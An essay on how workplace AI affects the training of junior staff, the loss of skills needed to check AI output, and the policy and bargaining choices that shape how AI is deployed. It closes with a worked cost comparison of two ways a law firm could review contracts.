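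Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, juniors may learn from weaker experts. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each junior becomes as good as the expert she works for. Suppose a leading lawyer employs ten juniors, then adopts AI and needs only six. The other four find jobs with a weaker lawyer who couldn't get staff before. Total output rises at first, but the next generation has six excellent lawyers from that office instead of ten, and they in turn have fewer juniors to teach.

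The displaced juniors might gladly pay to stay, but they have no savings, and a bank can't repossess knowledge if they default on a loan. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The outcome reverses if AI lets the leading lawyer take on many more cases. If her old caseload now needs six juniors and she takes on twice as many cases, she would employ 12. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but the evidence that displaced graduates move to weaker firms is only anecdotal.

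### Could AI do the teaching?

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) treats AI tutoring as the most serious counterargument. One-to-one tutoring works very well but costs too much to give everyone, and AI could make it cheap. The essay's answer is that students mostly ask AI for answers, not hints. That is one professor's impression, but it fits the experiments in which people learned little from answers they copied.

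Current models can explain a tax rule or a programming error at any hour, so the technology is no longer the main obstacle to teaching juniors with AI. For this teaching to replace junior work, employers would have to give juniors time to attempt tasks that AI could finish sooner. The AI would also have to convey knowledge that experts find hard to put into words. Ide assumes that people can get such knowledge only by working closely with an expert. The customer-support agents are a partial counterexample, since they probably learned some of it from their AI assistant. Surgical residents would still need hands-on practice with the instruments.

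Singh and colleagues' model can make this disagreement precise. If people learn just by working alongside a functioning AI, and don't need its failures for practice, the most they can learn becomes φ(1 − π). This maximum rises from 0.5φ at 50% reliability to 0.95φ at 95%, whereas in the original version it falls as reliability improves. Whether better AI makes it easier or harder to become an expert therefore depends on how much people need to struggle with problems alone.

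### Does anyone still need the skill?

Firms can lose some skills without harm, such as typing in cheque amounts that software can read. But losing a skill is a problem when people also use it to check the AI's work.

*Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that losing practice matters for some kinds of checking and not for others. Film critics, for example, judge camerawork without operating cameras. The effect depends partly on whether people can judge quality from the finished product. A reader can see that a paragraph is clumsy, but a set of accounts can add up perfectly and still rest on an invoice that nobody examined. It also depends on whether people can learn what to look for without producing the work themselves. They might train on simulated examples when the quality is visible, and a record of how the AI did the work might help when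 it isn't. If neither is practical, they may need to do a modest amount of the work to keep their judgment sound.

So the claim that lost skills don't matter has to be judged task by task. It is plausible for software that thorough tests can check, but less so for a tax return whose errors surface only in an audit. Singh and colleagues note that AI already generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it. The INSEAD paper offers a framework for sorting such cases but doesn't test how well non-practitioners check AI output.

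### Could AI stop needing checks?

If AI makes few enough mistakes, a shortage of people who can catch them matters much less. The software company that He and colleagues studied already skips human review for many code changes, with no obvious fall in quality. Waymo's cars complete rides without a driver, though a remote specialist can still help when the road is ambiguous.

The more a mistake costs, the more reliable the AI has to be before a firm can stop checking its work. In the bonus example, 90% reliability was enough for the firm to stop checking when an error cost $1,000, but not when it cost $100,000. A firm also has to know how often the AI makes mistakes on the firm's own work, and finding that out takes someone who can recognise them. Taylor objects that firms will keep giving better AI harder problems, so there will always be some that it gets wrong. That describes the past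 few years well, but AI is improving too fast to be confident that it will always be true.

Whether a firm should keep training juniors also depends on how soon AI needs hardly any checking. A partner who is 45 today can work for another 20 years. If AI reaches that point by the late 2030s, a firm that stops training juniors now will have saved a lot of money and lost little. If it takes until the 2050s, most of the firm's experts will have retired by then. Nobody knows which will happen, but the tax office can prepare for both. It needs only one or two new partners a year, so it could train a few juniors thoroughly and let AI do most of the other junior work. That would be a fairly cheap way to guard against a shortage of experts, unless a rival hired those juniors away as soon as they were good.

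## Who chooses how AI is deployed, and what can change the choice?

Developers, employers, managers and workers each make part of the choice, and often nobody makes it as a whole. A software company decides what its tool does by default, an employer buys the tool and sets targets, and a worker with a deadline decides how closely to read the output. A tax office could keep training a few juniors while AI prepared most of the simple returns, but someone would have to make that decision and defend it whenever the office was busy.

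### The tool's defaults

People delegate more in some products than in others, even for similar work. Anthropic (2026) compared sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, with conversations in its chat and office tools, and rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided by itself. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. A typical blog post took 13 exchanges in the chat and office tools, but one instruction in Claude Code.

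Claude Code runs on the strongest models more often, but the gap remained when both products used the same model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people also choose the product, and someone who wants a finished post without discussing it may open Claude Code for that reason. The comparison therefore can't show how much the interface itself changes what people do.

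Coding has also been moving from Claude's chat website to more automated workflows that use its programming interface (API). Yet in the same February 2026 data, Anthropic found that the automated share of use fell on both the website and the API.

Both can be true. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 40 coding sessions move from chat to the API. The number of them that are automated rises from 20 to 28, and nothing else changes.

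| Where people use the AI | Automated before | Automated after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 44 of 100 (44%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| API | 90 of 100 (90%) | 118 of 140 (84%) |
| Total | 134 of 200 (67%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |

The automated share falls in both chat and the API but rises overall, because coding was more automated than other chat use and less automated than other API use. Separate figures for each product can therefore miss an overall shift towards automation, or show one that didn't happen.

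Individuals don't necessarily delegate more as they gain experience. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to go back and forth. (They may have differed from the start, and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.)

### Changing the process but not the job

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around what AI can do, though 36% expected to fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within a year. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all of them involved in their companies' AI projects.

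In the same survey, 64% said they were redesigning key processes around AI or transforming the business more deeply, so at least 48% of the companies must have been changing how work flows without redesigning the jobs of the people who do it. In interviews, some leaders said their companies were automating entry-level work such as data entry and reconciliation first, and worried about where future senior staff would come from. Deloitte sells advice on this kind of redesign. The survey is also more than a year old, so the 84% may well be lower now.

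Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a more recent study, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Some of these firms automate from the top down, some let employees experiment, and some reorganise roles around AI. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. The companies are all Anthropic's customers, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy.

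One way to reorganise is to move people towards work that AI can't do yet, as Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*. This is sensible, but the firm has to redefine the job each time a new model can do more of it.

Managers may also not know how their staff use AI. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the same study, one executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had some reason to keep quiet, since only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit directly benefited employees, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Some supervisors also used AI-written reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about any drop in efficiency. Managers who monitor staff this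 closely may learn less about which tasks they delegate, and so have less information for dividing up the work.

### Recruiters who felt in control

Workers can hand over a judgment to AI without noticing. For *Resume-ing Control*, researchers interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. Most insisted that they made the hiring decisions themselves and that AI did only low-level work. But AI had often written the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and summarised the candidate's answers.

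One recruiter pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. Another recruiter "almost blindly" moved the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved on to the next stage. She still felt in control because she had told the agent what to look for and was responsible for the result.

The recruiter often sees only the candidates the AI has selected, even though a person is supposed to check the AI's output in each of these cases. She can reject a bad candidate, but she won't notice a good one the AI filtered out unless she reads the rejected applications.

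The recruiters did not entirely choose this arrangement. Some had been told by their superiors to use AI, including one whose company had made it a corporate goal for the following year. Others saw colleagues close cases faster with AI. Applicants were also using AI to apply for more jobs, including ones they weren't qualified for, so recruiters used it to filter the extra applications. Without it, they would have had far more to read than a few years earlier.

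The study relies on 22 recruiters' accounts of their own work, and the researchers sought out recruiters who already used AI. Each recruiter was interviewed only once, so the study can't show how their habits changed over time. But the gap between what the recruiters said about their control and what they described doing is hard to dismiss, because both come from the same people.

### Pressure to automate

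AI agents now produce more than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

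A company in this position can produce less, find quicker ways to check, or check less. Anthropic's employees have started building tools to monitor their agents, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy relative to technical expertise. Juniors also make up a smaller share of its technical hires. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents, but other firms will face the same shortage of attention as they use more agents.

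Taxes can favour automation too. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, note that the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to replace them. Suppose an employee can do a task for $100 before tax and an AI system can do it for $110. If the tax is 25% on labour and 5% on software, the employee costs the firm $125 and the AI system costs $115.50. The firm automates the task even though the AI system costs more before tax.

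Managers may also want workers who are easier to replace. For example, a team might create $100 of value and earn $60, leaving the firm $40, though its members could earn only $40 elsewhere. If the firm then buys an AI system that lets anyone do the work but lowers the value to $95, it can pay $40 and keep $55. Its profit rises even though the work has become less productive. Acemoglu and a co-author found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

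### Reasons to keep people involved

The risk of mistakes, however, discourages firms from automating decisions. A firm is still responsible for a decision it automates and may have to explain it to a customer, as when a bank refuses a loan. Only 21% of the companies that Deloitte surveyed had a mature system for governing AI agents, although 74% planned to use agents within two years. That could slow adoption, or many firms could deploy agents before they know who is responsible for them.

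Regulation sometimes requires trained people. In the United States, for example, an aircraft mechanic without a federal certificate has to work under someone who has one. Other rules let companies decide how their workers use AI. According to the Digital Skills & Jobs Platform, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply or use AI to take measures so that their staff understand it well enough. A company could comply by teaching staff about AI errors without giving them time to check for them.

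If a firm has few experts who can check an AI's work, it may limit what the AI does, or it may instead have the AI answer the questions that used to take up the experts' time.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that the market produces too little of it. Besides the incentives above, they blame a belief in the field that the highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities, and developers who have built their businesses around selling automation. They acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation, so their claim about the market rests on anecdotal evidence.

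Their nine proposals include taxing labour and software more equally, enforcing competition law, and funding research on AI that works well with people. They would also use the government's power as a buyer. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money makes up 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that a government can get a technology adopted quickly, but not that it can pick one that raises workers' skills.

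Another proposal would give workers more control over how their expertise is used. When a company trains an AI system on its best employees' work, as the software company did with its top support agents' chats, those employees help build a tool that may make them less valuable. A right to payment would give them a share of the gain and might make them more willing to pass on what they know.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI is better suited to collaborating with experts than to replacing them, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope or a good adviser can be useful without meeting that standard. They wrote this in February 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. The argument is now weaker for work such as coding, where tests can catch many errors. Their points about taxes and bargaining power don't depend on this argument.

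### Can a government tell which AI will help?

Gans, an economist, objects that nobody can reliably sort technologies in this way. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that lets more people do expert work both expands their abilities and lowers the price of that expertise. Teaching everyone to read does the same, and few people call that bad for workers. Gans thinks economists should identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before promoting particular kinds of AI.

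*Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, a 2023 post on the blog Noahpinion, similarly argues that someone in 1870 could not have predicted how each new technology would affect jobs and wages over the following decades, and that economists would struggle to work it out even now. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, likewise says the effects depend on millions of business decisions.

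Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support the objection. They discuss a search tool that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions, and call it pro-worker only tentatively. If examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, their expertise becomes more valuable. If they only do the same work faster, the patent office may need fewer of them. A government that subsidised the tool would not know which result it was paying for, because the tool is the same in both cases.

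But the objection is weaker against some of the proposals than others. Taxing labour and software at the same rate doesn't require predicting which AI will help workers. A public hospital has to buy some system anyway, and before signing the contract it can ask who will check the system's output.

Judging a narrow change after trying it is easier than predicting the future of a technology. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform that added a tool to convert speech to text and back for couriers with hearing impairments, who had trouble phoning customers. The tool closed the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers. The developers had found a specific obstacle and could measure whether removing it helped.

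### Help that makes training unnecessary

Promoting augmentation over automation would not reliably protect skills or pay. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI system that watches through a camera on an aircraft mechanic's hard hat and gives instructions so clear that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them. A person still does the repair with the AI's help, so this is augmentation in the usual sense, but the job no longer needs special training. American aircraft mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, and an airline would probably have little reason to keep paying that if the system worked.

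They contrast it with an assistant that suggests tests to a trained mechanic and creates practice cases for her. Both systems help a person repair an aircraft, so a subsidy for "AI that assists workers" could pay for either. Acemoglu and colleagues recognise this problem. They regard only one of their five categories of technology, the one that creates new tasks, as clearly good for workers. They say that tools that let less expert people do expert work have mixed effects.

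The certification rule would limit how far an airline could go with the first system. But another of the nine proposals would loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners with better tools could do some of what doctors do. That would open good jobs to more people, but licensing can also keep a trained person in charge of checking the AI's work. The decision to loosen a rule should depend on whether someone without the licence can catch the AI's errors.

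### Agreements and professional rules

Workers can sometimes negotiate over AI directly. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America then reached an agreement with the studios. Studios could not require writers to use AI software, but writers could use it with the studio's consent. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them was generated by AI, and could not use such material to reduce a writer's credit.

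The agreement gave writers some say in the choice of mode, which few employees have in their own jobs. It also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which may help beginners more than the AI clauses do. The agreement's effect on employment is hard to isolate because studios were cutting back on new series at the same time.

German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The employer could not see what employees typed, so the council's right to a say over monitoring did not apply. This right gives employees influence over systems that record their work, but much less over whether the worker or the AI does the drafting and checking.

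Professional rules usually concern responsibility. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, lawyers remain responsible for work they do with it, and how much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task. A law firm can follow this guidance and still choose to deploy AI in very different ways.

### Two ways to review a contract

Suppose a team at a law firm reviews 60 supplier contracts a week, listing the risky clauses in each and proposing changes. Without AI, a new graduate spends four hours on each contract and a partner spends half an hour checking the work. Graduates cost the firm $100 an hour, associates with a few years' experience $150, and partners $300, so the week's work costs $33,000.

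The firm could have AI review each contract first and an associate check the result, with a partner looking at one contract in ten. Or it could have a graduate review the contract first, then compare her list with the AI's, and take any disagreements to a partner. These figures are invented and leave out the price of the AI:

| | AI reviews first | Graduate reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | AI | Graduate, before seeing the AI's review |
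| Who checks | Associate, sometimes a partner | AI, then a partner |
| Time per contract | 1 associate hour, plus 1 partner hour for one contract in ten | 3 graduate hours, plus 15 partner minutes |
| Whom the firm needs | One or two associates | Four or five graduates |
| What juniors practise | Finding errors in a finished review | Reading contracts, judging risk and wording changes |
| Cost per week | $10,800 | $22,500 |

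The first design needs experienced people because the worst errors may be omissions. An associate who has reviewed hundreds of contracts may notice that the AI's list fails to flag a missing limit on liability, while a graduate sees no obvious mistake. The second design can use graduates because they get a correction on every contract, but it costs more than twice as much.

A partner whose bonus depends on this year's profit would choose the first design. If a missed clause costs $50,000 on average, the second design would have to prevent one more missed clause in about every 250 contracts for error prevention alone to justify its extra cost. That may be plausible with a mediocre AI system, but it becomes less plausible as the AI improves.

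Huxiu reports that some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors develop judgment. This probably teaches them a lot, but it takes up the time of the most expensive lawyers. Spending an hour together on each of the 60 contracts would cost $24,000 a week, more than having graduates do the first review.

The team could instead use the first design for 48 contracts and the second for 12 chosen at random. That would cost $13,140 a week, $2,340 more than having AI go first every time, and would give one graduate about 36 hours of real practice. The partner could also see what the AI misses, because a person would have reviewed those 12 contracts without seeing its answer. If the AI no longer missed anything important, the firm would have evidence for relying on it more.

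With a deadline to meet, the graduate could easily start with the AI's list and, like the recruiters, come to think of it as her own review. The firm could set its software to show her the AI's review only after she has submitted hers, but she could still paste the contract into another chatbot. The partner would have to ask her to explain her reasoning and give her the three hours to do the review herself.
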